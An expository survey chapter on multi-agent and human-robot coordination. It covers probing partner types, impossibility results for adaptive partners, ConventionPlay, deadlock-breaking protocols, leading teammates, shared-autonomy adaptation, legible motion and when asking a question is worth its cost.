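The guarantee for the type-based method covers only predictions about the course the interaction actually takes, so it can hold even if the agent never learns its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner who plays C as long as the agent does. After the agent plays D, one type of partner switches permanently to D with probability 0.1, and another type does so with probability 0.5. An agent that always plays C predicts its partner perfectly but never learns which type it has. If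 the agent starts out considering the two types equally likely, then plays D and sees the partner switch, the second type becomes 83% likely. The agent cannot repeat the test to be surer, because the switch is permanent.

### Paying for information

To tell apart partner types that have behaved alike, the agent has to probe by creating a situation in which they would act differently. Probing usually reduces the immediate reward.

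An agent should give up no more reward to get a piece of information than the information is expected to add. In the original corridor example, the robot would earn 0.7 by stopping if it could not see the person's first move. If it sees the move and responds as well as it can, its expected reward is 0.58 × 0.79 + 0.42 × 0.71, or about 0.76. Seeing the move therefore adds about 0.06. The robot in this example loses nothing by watching, but one that had to slow down to see the move should do so only if slowing down reduced its expected reward by less than that.

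Driving was an early case. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) notes that a car's sensors can measure many physical facts about the traffic accurately, but the car can only infer another driver's intentions and aggressiveness. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues studied this problem in a 2016 robotics paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (cited in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, 2025). A car that wants to change lanes could edge towards the line and see whether the driver behind makes room. An attentive driver and a distracted one may look the same until the car does this. The manoeuvre has to be small enough to be safe if the driver turns out to be distracted.

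An agent may not need a separate rule for when to probe. Albrecht and colleagues' planner works out how each possible action would change its later beliefs, so it probes whenever the expected later gain outweighs the immediate loss. This works only if the partner's true type is among the candidates and the planner looks far enough ahead. Mirsky and colleagues describe MeLIBA, which instead trains a policy across many partners until it learns to take actions that reveal information about its partner.

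A probe can also test whether the partner would accept something better. Suppose a robot and a cook have a routine that earns 6 a round. Another routine would earn 10 if both followed it, and a mismatch earns 0. The cook has a chance q of being an adaptive partner, who will switch after seeing the robot use the better routine k times. Otherwise the cook will never switch, and the robot goes back to the old routine after k rounds. With N rounds left, keeping the old routine earns 6N, while probing earns (N − k)(6 + 4q) on average. Probing is worthwhile when

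q > 1.5k / (N − k).

With 20 rounds left, probing is worthwhile only if q is above about 8% for a cook who needs to see the new routine once, 26% for one who needs to see it three times, and 64% for one who needs to see it six times. A cook who needs to see it ten times isn't worth probing. If the cook can answer a question, asking may well be more efficient than any of these probes.

The robot also has to know roughly how large k is. If it gives up after two rounds with a cook who would have switched after three, it loses 12 and wrongly concludes that the cook can't adapt.

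### Partners who can always outlast the test

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that this problem has no general solution. In their setting, Alice and Bob play the same matrix game forever, and Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. They compare her long-run average reward with what she would have earned by playing the best single action in every round.

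Loftin and Oliehoek first have to exclude partners who permanently stop cooperating after one unexpected action. In their example, there are two equally good conventions, each worth 2, and two possible Bobs. Each Bob follows a different convention and switches forever to a safe action worth 1 if Alice ever departs from it. Alice's first move suits one Bob and permanently spoils the game with the other, so learning can't help her, and she can do no better than pick at random and average 1.5. They think it reasonable to imagine a partner who retreats to a safe action when the other player doesn't behave as expected.

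So they assume a forgiving Bob, meaning that if Alice settles on one action and keeps to it forever, her long-run average will be the same as if she had played it from the beginning, whatever she did before. Even so, for any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is a forgiving Bob with whom she does worse than if she always played the best single action. In a game where the players earn 1 for choosing the same one of N actions and 0 otherwise, the shortfall can reach or exceed any value below ½((N − 2)/N)², which is about 0.06 a round with three actions and 0.32 with ten.

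The proof uses a different Bob depending on what Alice does in the long run. If her algorithm eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he would reliably match an action she was unlikely to settle on, but she never discovers this. If her algorithm never stops experimenting, Bob estimates how long she will stick with each trial and starts matching her only after that, so each trial ends just before it would have succeeded. A third part of the proof combines the two Bobs to cover algorithms that might do either.

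This Bob is an extreme case because his strategy is designed to defeat Alice's particular algorithm. Pedestrians don't choose how to walk in order to defeat one robot's learning rule. If Alice's algorithm might either settle or keep experimenting, Bob's strategy may be impossible for any computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm can succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

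However, a milder version of the difficulty is quite realistic. Bob might respond to whatever Alice has done most often, a rule known as fictitious play. If two conventions are equally good and Alice has followed one for 50 rounds, she has to follow the other for more than 50 before Bob switches. An adequate test therefore takes longer the more rounds they have already played, which is another reason to test early.

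The theorem implies that an agent needs some assumption about how its partner adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs about the agent. One way to do this is with a cognitive hierarchy, a model from behavioural economics in which partners at level 0 follow fixed strategies, those at level 1 respond as well as they can to level 0, and so on.

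### Training an agent to probe

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained an agent with partners from the bottom two levels of such a hierarchy. They object that most earlier methods train an agent only with partners whose conventions are fixed. An agent trained that way, they argue, learns to follow, and will then accept a poor convention even from a partner who could have switched to a better one.

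Sriraman and colleagues begin with 30 or 40 policies trained by self-play from different seeds. They pair every policy with every other and record the rewards in a cross-play matrix, in which each row shows how one policy did with all the rest. Policies that follow the same convention do well and badly with the same partners, so their rows look alike. A standard clustering algorithm then groups similar rows, and each group counts as one convention. They also tried matrix factorisation, which approximates the matrix using a small set of conventions. For both methods, they set the number of conventions in advance.

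The groups are also useful for balancing the training partners, because self-play finds some conventions far more often than others. In a side experiment with four conventions, most of the self-play policies followed the one that was easiest to discover. When Sriraman and colleagues drew training partners equally from each convention, the agent's score rose by up to 40% with test partners who were spread evenly across the four. Real partners may not be spread evenly, just as nearly everyone in a given country drives on the same side.

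In the second stage, Sriraman and colleagues create the adaptive partners. For each one, they pick at least two of the conventions, but not all, and train a best response to policies that follow those conventions. The resulting partner can switch conventions, but only among those picked for it.

In the final stage, the agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. It gets no explicit reward for probing, but learns to probe because a partner who can follow only a poor convention may at first look the same as a partner who could be led to a better one.

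Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three games:

- In the repeated matrix game, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and earn a reward only when they match. Each sees the other's last three actions.
- In the rendezvous game, two players moving on a plane have to meet at one of six landmarks. They earn nothing until they get there.
- In Task-Relay, two players build an object by one of five routes, such as welding or riveting. Only one can hold the object at a time and changing tools takes time, so a good pair has one player prepare the next tool while the other works.

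Each game has a version in which all conventions are worth the same, one in which some are worth more than others, and one in which every convention has a different value. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the clustering version of ConventionPlay, for Fictitious Co-Play (a standard way of training one agent with many self-play partners), and for the best of seven rival agents in each row. The adaptive partners here are learned and have limited repertoires.

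| Game and payoffs | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed | Best rival, fixed | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptive | Best rival, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, equal | 94.42 | 95.16 | 95.58 | 85.52 | 65.93 | 71.98 |
| Matrix, some better | 41.21 | 41.76 | 41.82 | 50.47 | 26.03 | 47.05 |
| Matrix, all different | 36.56 | 37.44 | 37.44 | 52.63 | 24.03 | 48.12 |
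| Rendezvous, equal | 91.07 | 89.42 | 97.54 | 93.46 | 89.33 | 94.43 |
| Rendezvous, some better | 65.80 | 60.33 | 66.00 | 72.58 | 58.44 | 62.93 |
| Rendezvous, all different | 60.58 | 56.49 | 56.49 | 66.11 | 53.73 | 53.73 |
| Task-Relay, equal | 83.12 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 83.22 | 82.72 | 82.72 |
| Task-Relay, some better | 74.28 | 78.17 | 81.31 | 75.12 | 43.40 | 53.76 |
| Task-Relay, all different | 44.70 | 38.88 | 44.26 | 53.66 | 14.45 | 14.45 |

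An agent can score low without playing poorly. When each convention has a different value, many partners can follow only the less valuable ones, and even a perfect agent would score far below 100 with them.

With adaptive partners, ConventionPlay beat every rival in eight of the nine rows of the results table, though one of those leads was negligible. With fixed partners, it trailed the best rival in seven rows. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5% when conventions differ in value, but some of the results show larger losses. In Task-Relay with some conventions better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74.28, seven points below the best rival's 81.31. Sriraman and colleagues also describe the results as level when all conventions are worth the same, but with fixed partners there were gaps of more than six points in both the rendezvous game and Task-Relay.

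ConventionPlay gained a lot with adaptive partners in the equal-payoff matrix game, where there was no better convention to find, so finding one can't be the whole explanation for its advantage. Two agents that both try to follow can also fail to settle on any convention, and an agent that sometimes leads avoids this.

Sriraman and colleagues examined probing directly in the matrix game with all payoffs different by pairing each agent with a partner who played only the least valuable action. Most of the other agents matched the partner within one to three rounds. ConventionPlay first tried other actions for three to six rounds, or 15% to 30% of a 20-round game. In the rendezvous game, it took a more winding path, heading towards a better landmark and turning back if the partner didn't follow.

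### How many partners have to adapt

Whether the probing is worthwhile depends on how common adaptive partners are. In the matrix game with all payoffs different, ConventionPlay scores 0.88 less than Fictitious Co-Play with fixed partners (36.56 against 37.44) and 28.60 more with adaptive ones (52.63 against 24.03). If a share a of partners adapt, ConventionPlay has the higher average when

28.60a > 0.88(1 − a), which means a > 0.03.

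On these figures, an agent should probe if more than about 3% of its partners can adapt. That threshold depends on what the adaptive partners are like. Those in the table were made by the same method as ConventionPlay's own training partners, but from different starting policies. Sriraman and colleagues also wrote adaptive partners by hand. Each plays a default action until it sees the agent play one particular alternative, then copies that alternative for the rest of the game. With these partners, ConventionPlay scored 17.24 and Fictitious Co-Play 14.87, so the gain shrinks to 2.37 and the threshold rises to about 27%.

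Whether probing is worthwhile also depends on how losses are measured. Three wasted rounds with a partner whose only convention earns little reward hardly affect the average score, but they use up a good part of what that partnership could have earned. Sriraman and colleagues also report the percentage of the possible reward that the agent obtained with each partner. By that measure, ConventionPlay got 86% with fixed partners in this game and Fictitious Co-Play got 95%. With the learned adaptive partners, they got 81% and 39%, so ConventionPlay does better overall if more than about 18% of partners are adaptive. With the hand-written adaptive partners, they got 51% and 49%, which raises that break-even share to above 80%. A designer who wants the agent to do well with every partner, including those with few options, has less reason to make it probe.

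All the partners that Sriraman and colleagues tested were programs, and the games had only five to eight conventions, which the researchers could list in advance. If an agent ignores an established routine for six rounds out of 20, a person might decide that the agent is faulty and stop paying attention to it, which an adaptive program would not do. Researchers in human-robot interaction have modelled how readily people adapt, for instance by assuming that a person considers only the last few rounds. An agent would need such an estimate for the people it works with to determine which side of the break-even share it is on.

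## Leading, following, and breaking a deadlock

Two partners who are both willing to adapt can still get stuck. Suppose a robot keeps right in a corridor and the person coming towards it keeps left, so they block each other. Each then switches to what the other just did, and they block each other again. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, mention that this is jokingly called the "pavement tango".

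Partners with short memories are prone to deadlock. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1999) studies players who respond to their partner's most frequent action, a rule called fictitious play. Players who remember only a limited number of rounds may fail to coordinate with a copy of themselves, while players who remember every round succeed with probability 1.

After a miss, the robot can stay with its own choice, switch to the person's last choice, or toss a coin between the two. The table shows how many more rounds the pair needs on average to match if neither changes strategy.

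| | Person stays | Person moves | Person tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays | never succeeds | 1 | 2 |
| Robot moves | 1 | never succeeds | 2 |
| Robot tosses a coin | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The pair gets stuck if both stay or both move, so deciding who stays is itself a coordination problem. Tossing a coin is the robot's only option in the table that works with every partner. A robot that knows something about the person can do better. If it expects the person to move with probability 0.7, it should stay, which gets them past each other in the next round 70% of the time instead of 50%. But if the person makes the same estimate about the robot, both will stay.

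### Tossing a coin after a miss

When both partners toss a coin, they are using what Kuusisto and Rönnholm call the wait-or-move protocol, which works for any number of conventions. Suppose there are m equally good conventions with nothing to tell them apart, and each partner sees what the other chose.

In the first round each partner picks at random, and they match with probability 1/m. If they miss, each then picks between just two conventions, its own first choice and the partner's, with equal probability. They now match half the time, so they need two more rounds on average. A first miss therefore leads to an average of three rounds in total, and the expected number of rounds is

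1/m + 3(1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m.

That is 2 rounds in the corridor, where m = 2, and 2.8 with ten conventions. It stays below 3 for any number of conventions, because the first miss always narrows the choice to two.

In the corridor, no rule that both partners share can give them more than a ½ chance of getting past each other on the next try. Suppose each stays with probability x after a miss. They get past only if one stays and the other moves, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). This is highest at x = ½, where it equals ½.

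The protocol sets no upper limit on the number of rounds, but long deadlocks are rare. The chance that the two are still blocked after five rounds is about 3%. However, Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two machines using the same pseudorandom number generator could swap sides in exactly the same rounds and never get past each other. A person's choices won't be synchronised with a robot's, but those of two robots of the same model might be.

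### Choosing what neither partner has tried

With three options, the partners can do better than toss a coin. Suppose a robot and a person are carrying a table out of a room with three identical doors, and the table moves only if they pull towards the same door. The robot pulls towards door 1 and the person towards door 2. If both repeat their choice, or both switch to the other's, they fail again. But door 3 is now the only door neither has tried, which makes it a focal point, like the only crossroads on one of Schelling's maps. If both pull towards it, they succeed.

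Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this protocol loop avoidance, because each player avoids any choice that could leave the pair in a position equivalent to their current one. With three options, it guarantees a match by the second round. The expected number of rounds is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2, or about 1.67, compared with 2.33 for wait-or-move.

With a larger odd number of options, the partners keep choosing at random among those that neither has tried. Each time they pick different options, they use up two, so eventually only one is left.

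| Number of options | Wait-or-move, average rounds | Loop avoidance, average rounds | Loop avoidance, most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.78 | 3.67 | 5 |

From seven options upwards, wait-or-move is faster on average, but only loop avoidance guarantees a match within a fixed number of rounds.

No symmetric protocol, one that treats both partners and all the options alike, can guarantee a match when the number of options is even. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020), a preprint of the same work, gives a short proof. Since both partners follow the same rule, each could always happen to make the choice that mirrors the other's. If they mirror each other among options they have already tried, they miss. If they choose among untried options, they may also miss, because those options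 disappear two at a time and an even number never falls to one. In the corridor, the first miss leaves no untried option.

A robot and a person are not really symmetric, since anyone can see which of them is the robot. A rule that the robot always stays put while the person steps around it would end the deadlock in one round. But the opposite rule would work just as well, so choosing between them is another arbitrary convention.

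### Can reasoning alone select the protocol?

Much of this goes back to *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990), which studies repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. The players use precedents as focal points to reach and maintain coordination. In some examples, they start with actions that earn less than another action whatever the partner does, hoping to create a useful precedent. Kuusisto and Rönnholm credit Haller and Crawford with essentially identifying the best ways to play with two and three options.

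Goyal and Janssen object in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996) that players cannot work out which protocol to follow from rationality alone. Suppose two players with two options have just matched. They can keep matching if both repeat that choice or if both alternate between the options. The two plans are equally good, so one player may repeat while the other alternates, and they fail to match. Finding a convention therefore seems to require another convention about how to continue.

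A similar problem can arise in the corridor. Suppose the robot and the person each keep right and pass without trouble, with the robot on the window side. The person concludes that they both keep right, but the robot has learned to walk by the windows, and their one success is consistent with both rules. On the way back, the windows are on the robot's left, so it blocks the person.

Goyal and Janssen think that Bayesian learning has the same weakness. They describe a player who begins every round believing that the partner will probably change actions. If the partner never does, the two never coordinate. The player needs a prior that gives enough weight to what the partner does, and Goyal and Janssen argue that choosing such a prior already assumes a convention.

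They concede that the argument fails with three options. After a match, nothing distinguishes the two unused options, so repeating the successful one is the only sure way to match again. Kuusisto and Rönnholm extend this reply by proving that for every number of options except four, exactly one protocol has the shortest average time. They suggest that rational players should therefore adopt it.

This reply only partly answers the objection. In Kuusisto and Rönnholm's game, play stops at the first match, so the players never have to decide whether to repeat or alternate. The unique protocol also depends on what the players want. With seven options, a player who wants the shortest average time uses wait-or-move, while one who wants the shortest maximum time uses loop avoidance. If these two play each other and miss, the first then chooses between the two options already tried and the second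 chooses among the other five, so they are certain to miss again.

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, suggest that simplicity helps players single out one of several good strategies, and report experiments that support much of their theory. If they are right, most people would repeat what worked, because repeating is simpler than alternating. An agent can reasonably act on this guess with a human partner, even though rationality doesn't require it.

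### Leading a partner to a better convention

When one convention is better than another, an agent may have good reason to commit to the better one and let the partner adjust. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, calculate how to do this with a teammate who follows a known rule. The teammate assumes that the agent will keep acting as it has recently, and picks the action that would then earn the most. In one of their examples, the agent is a new trading program working alongside an old one that the firm depends on and can't easily change.

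The matrix below is theirs, with names added for the actions. Both players receive the same payoff.

| | Teammate: old routine | Teammate: halfway | Teammate: new routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: old routine | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent: halfway | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent: new routine | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has settled on the old routine, which earns 25 a round. The new one would earn 40, but the teammate will not switch first, because the old routine is the best response to an agent that also follows it.

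Suppose the teammate considers only the agent's last action. If the agent jumps straight to the new routine, the pair earns 0 in that round and 40 in every later one. If it goes through the halfway action, the pair earns 10, then 33, then 40 from the third round onwards. The halfway route takes one round longer to reach 40, but it earns 43 over the first two rounds, against 40 for the jump. After three rounds, the halfway route has earned 83 and the jump 80, both more than the 75 from the old routine.

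The jump becomes the best route when the teammate has a longer memory. If the teammate considers the agent's last three actions, the agent has to follow the new routine twice before the teammate switches, so the jump includes two rounds that earn 0. The halfway route includes two rounds that earn 10 and three that earn 33. Compared with earning 40 every round, the jump loses 80 and the halfway route loses 81. Stone and colleagues also favour the jump, but report a wider gap. They seem to have counted the starting round, which is the same on both routes, as a loss of 15 on one and 25 on the other.

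Gradual routes matter more when players have more actions to choose from. Stone and colleagues generated random games for a teammate with a one-round memory. A gradual route was best from at least one starting point in only 44 of 1,000 games with three actions per player, but in 928 of 1,000 with ten.

The teammate may also make mistakes. In another of their games, the players earn 100 if both follow the best convention and 99 if both follow the next best, but they lose less under the second when the teammate does something else. If the teammate acts at random 40% of the time, the expected payoffs are 93.8 and 94.1, so the agent should lead the teammate to the second convention. With a forgetful or distracted person, an agent may also do better with a convention under which mistakes do less harm.

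Finding the best route becomes much harder as the teammate's memory grows. In 30 seconds on a laptop, the algorithm could solve games with 60 actions each when the teammate remembered one round, but only four actions each when it remembered five. But the agent does not need a longer memory than its teammate. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if a partner's behaviour depends only on the last few rounds, the agent has a best response that depends only on those rounds too.

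Stone and colleagues assume that the agent knows the teammate's rule and that the game lasts long enough to recoup the early losses. ConventionPlay, the agent trained to probe, has to find out whether its partner can be led. Stone and colleagues also leave open what happens if the teammate is trying to lead too. If both sides hold out for different conventions, they are deadlocked.

### How people lead each other

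People also accept short-term losses to lead a partner. In *Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012), 64 students played two games with three actions each, keeping the same partner for all 20 rounds of a game. In every round, they also stated what they expected their partner to do. Some repeatedly chose their part of the equilibrium even when, given their stated beliefs, another action would have earned them more. Hyndman and colleagues call these players teachers. The partners' payoffs differed, so these were not pure coordination games.

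About half the pairs settled on the equilibrium. In many of the others, one player had tried to teach and then given up. Teaching can easily go wrong, even in a pair that eventually succeeds. In one such pair, the teacher chose the equilibrium action for five rounds but gave up in the sixth, the same round in which the learner first switched to it. The teacher started again in the seventh round, and both players kept to the equilibrium from the ninth round onwards.

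Hyndman and colleagues think the teacher is also learning how quickly the other player learns. A teacher who expects a quick learner may stop teaching once the partner turns out to be slow. Pairs settled less often when the researchers made teaching harder, for example by giving players a new partner every round. In data from another experiment, with several equilibria, players tried hard to teach the equilibrium they preferred, which seems to have delayed agreement.

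### Estimating whether a person will switch

A robot usually doesn't know whether a person will follow its lead. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that estimates this while it works. In their task, a person uses a joystick to steer a robotic arm towards one of two bottles on a table. The person starts towards the left bottle, but the robot has information that the right one is better, perhaps because the left one is too heavy.

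Nikolaidis and colleagues call each way of doing the task a mode, which here means going for the left bottle or the right one. Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person infers the robot's mode from its last few moves only. A move to the right suggests the right bottle, while a move straight ahead fits either. The person then adopts the inferred mode with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches as soon as the robot's mode is clear.

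The robot can't observe α directly, so it considers five possible values and updates their probabilities after each joystick movement. Suppose all five start equally likely, the person wants the left bottle, and the robot clearly moves right. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α if the person keeps pushing left, or by α if they switch to the right.

| Adaptability α | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals | If the person switches at once |
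|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The average estimate of α starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.25 after one refusal and 0.17 after two, but rises to 0.75 if the person switches at once. This example leaves out the inaccuracy in how people push a joystick. Because of that inaccuracy, the real robot has to estimate the person's current mode as well as α, and it keeps a probability for every combination of the two.

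The robot's reward must also depend on whether the person agrees with it. When two partners carry a table, disagreement stops the table from moving. With the joystick, however, only the robot moves the arm, so a robot rewarded just for getting the better bottle would ignore the person altogether. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for every step in which the robot appears to follow a different mode from the person's. In their experiment, the better bottle was worth 11, the other bottle 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32.

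With these numbers, disagreeing for up to three steps is worthwhile if it leads to the better bottle. If the person switches with probability α after each step, disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average. Insisting is then worthwhile if 0.32/α is less than 1, so α must be above about 0.32. This threshold is rough because it ignores how many steps are left, whereas the robot's planner takes the whole task into account. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), the robot begins by moving straight ahead and watches how the person responds. It then guides an adaptable person to the right-hand bottle and goes along with anyone who insists on the left-hand one.

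The robot doesn't always give way to a user who insists. Some simulated users with α = 0 happened to push straight ahead at first. By the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, it was already close to the bottle it considered better, so it carried on.

### What happened when people held the joystick

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot with 51 people. Each person said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better one. Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots. One robot always went for the better bottle, one always helped the person reach the bottle they wanted, and the third used the adaptation model.

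With the adaptation model, 9 of 16 people ended up at the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference ever changed bottles, so the robot's behaviour probably caused the difference. The average reward was significantly higher with the adaptation model than with the robot that followed people's preferences. The robot that ignored people scored highest, which was inevitable because it never went for the worse bottle.

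People also rated their trust in the robot on a five-point scale. The adaptive robot averaged 3.94, significantly more than the robot that ignored people. The robot that followed people's preferences was rated highest, but not significantly higher than the adaptive robot. With only 16 and 17 people in those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

The comparison with the robot that ignored people has another weakness. The researchers told the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving that warning to the people whose robot ignored them. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the warning.

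### Overriding what the person wants

One objection is that the robot overrides the person's preference. The people in the experiment had said which bottle they wanted, and the robot pushed for the other one. This is more troubling because assistive arms are meant to give people with limited use of their own arms more independence.

Nikolaidis and colleagues answer that the robot gives way when someone resists, and that this protects trust. Their results offer some support, since people trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that never gave way. But α measures only whether people switch, and people switch for different reasons. One person may realise that the robot has a better plan, while another may be tired of resisting with the joystick. The robot treats both as adaptable and leads both, so giving way after resistance protects determined people better than deferential ones.

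Trust is also different from getting what one wants. If someone prefers the left bottle for a reason that matters to them, the payoffs should include that reason. If it is worth more than the one point that separates the bottles, the left bottle is the better choice and the robot has no reason to lead. The designers also choose the penalty for disagreement. If it were more than 1 point per step, the robot would gain nothing from even one step of open disagreement.

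A robot can sometimes lead by showing the person the results of its actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe another model in which people learn from these results, and the robot may even fail on purpose to teach them. Seeing the results can give the person a reason to change their mind.

### When the robot is wrong about what is better

The robot may also be wrong about which convention is better. Let w be the chance that it is right, and suppose that choosing the right bottle gains 1 point and choosing the wrong one loses 1 point. Leading the person to the robot's bottle then gains 2w − 1 on average, minus 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Leading is therefore worthwhile only when w is above 0.66 if the person will switch after one step, 0.82 if they need two steps, and 0.98 if they need three.

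A mistaken robot does the most harm to the people who follow it most readily. In the experiment, the researchers defined the better bottle as the opposite of whatever each person had asked for, and 12 of 16 people still went along with the robot at least once. So a robot with the wrong information might well have led just as many.

The robot in the experiment could not discover such a mistake, because it treated a refusal as evidence only about the person's adaptability, not about the bottles. Suppose instead that it learns about the bottles from refusals too. It starts out 80% sure that its bottle is better, and people refuse 40% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. One refusal lowers its confidence to 67%, just enough to justify one more step of disagreement. A second lowers it to 50%, which removes any reason to insist. But the robot can't tell from the joystick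 alone whether the person is being stubborn or has noticed that the other bottle is cracked.

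## Signalling an intention or asking a question

A robot that meets a person in a corridor could say which side it will take or ask which side the person prefers. Either way, the person has to understand the robot, so speaking can replace one convention problem with another. If the robot says "I'll go left", the person may wonder whose left it means.

The light in Cat and Dog is a coded signal, which means something only to a partner who knows the code. A stranger can more or less work out other signals from things both sides already know. "I'll pass on the window side" relies on windows that both can see and on English, which is itself a set of conventions, but one the person very probably knows. A clear step towards the windows relies on the common assumption that things move towards where they are going.

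Whether an agent should signal its intention or ask a question depends on who can adjust. Asking works well with a human who sticks to one convention, because the agent can then adapt to it, whereas an announcement won't change what that human does. A human who can adapt and has no preference may only reply "whichever you like", so an announcement is quicker.

### Movement that shows where it is going

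Robots usually take the most efficient path to a goal, but that path may not show an observer early on where they are heading. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish predictable movement, which an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, from legible movement, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

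They assume that observers expect efficient movement and consider a path exponentially less likely the more it costs, where cost might mean length. Let V(G, x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from position x. After watching the robot move from its start S to its current position Q, the observer gives each goal a probability proportional to

P(G) × exp(V(G, S) − V(G, Q)),

where P(G) is the goal's probability before the robot moved. The exponent measures how much closer, in cost, the robot has come to that goal. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way:

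Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early on. One choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

For example, suppose a person is standing in a wide corridor and a robot wants to pass through the gap on its right. The two gaps are 4 metres ahead, one a metre to the right of the robot's current line and the other a metre to the left. The person initially thinks the robot is equally likely to choose either gap, and each metre the robot travels carries a penalty of 3. The robot can head straight for its gap, a path of 4.1 metres, or move a metre sideways first and then go straight ahead, a path of 5 metres.

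| Distance travelled | Chance the observer gives the right-hand gap, direct path | Same chance, sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 61% | 80% |
| 2 m | 78% | 86% |
| 3 m | 94% | 92% |
| 4 m | over 99% | 98% |

The direct path gives little indication at first of which gap the robot is heading for, because its first metre also brings the robot 0.85 metres closer to the wrong gap. By the third metre it is as clear as the sideways path, but the person then has less time to react. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rows, the direct path scores 0.77 and the sideways path scores 0.86.

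Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds a legible path by starting from the efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. The resulting paths bend away from the other goal, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. When three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is direct, because a bend either way would suggest one of the others.

In an online test of the idea, 432 people watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. They stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded fast, correct guesses, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, a significant but small difference. Random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

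The method also depends on the observer's idea of efficient movement matching the robot's model, though the match need not be exact. Viewers did not find HERB's supposedly predictable reach any closer to what they expected than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each gave a different answer. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Despite this mismatch, the exaggerated reach still made HERB's goal clearer.

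Too much exaggeration can make a robot's goal less clear. A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the limit on how inefficient the robot's path could be. Legibility rose at first as the limit increased, then levelled off. A follow-up with 90 people compared the best limit with one eight times as high. People who saw the more extreme path were less confident about the goal and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path may be.

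Some evidence also comes from people working alongside robots, which is harder to study than people guessing a robot's goal from a video. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible movement improved performance in a physical task with people, as well as their trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists several other studies in which legible movement made people feel safer or more comfortable.

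A robot that assists someone may have no goal of its own, but it can signal its guess about the user's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. Similar signals seem useful for conventions. A robot that moves slowly towards the side it thinks a person prefers gives that person a chance to correct it, much as a question would.

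### What an answer is worth

As with a probe, a question is worth asking only if the answer is expected to add more to the score than asking takes away. Suppose a kitchen robot is putting away clean knives and doesn't know where the cook keeps them. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the rack, 0.3 to the drawer and 0.1 to the tray. Putting the knives in the right place scores 10, and putting them in a wrong place scores 2 because the cook then has to look for them.

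If the robot doesn't ask, it should choose the rack, which gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. With a reliable answer to "Where do the knives go?" it would get 10. The answer therefore adds 3.2 to the expected reward, and the robot should ask when the penalty for interrupting is smaller than that.

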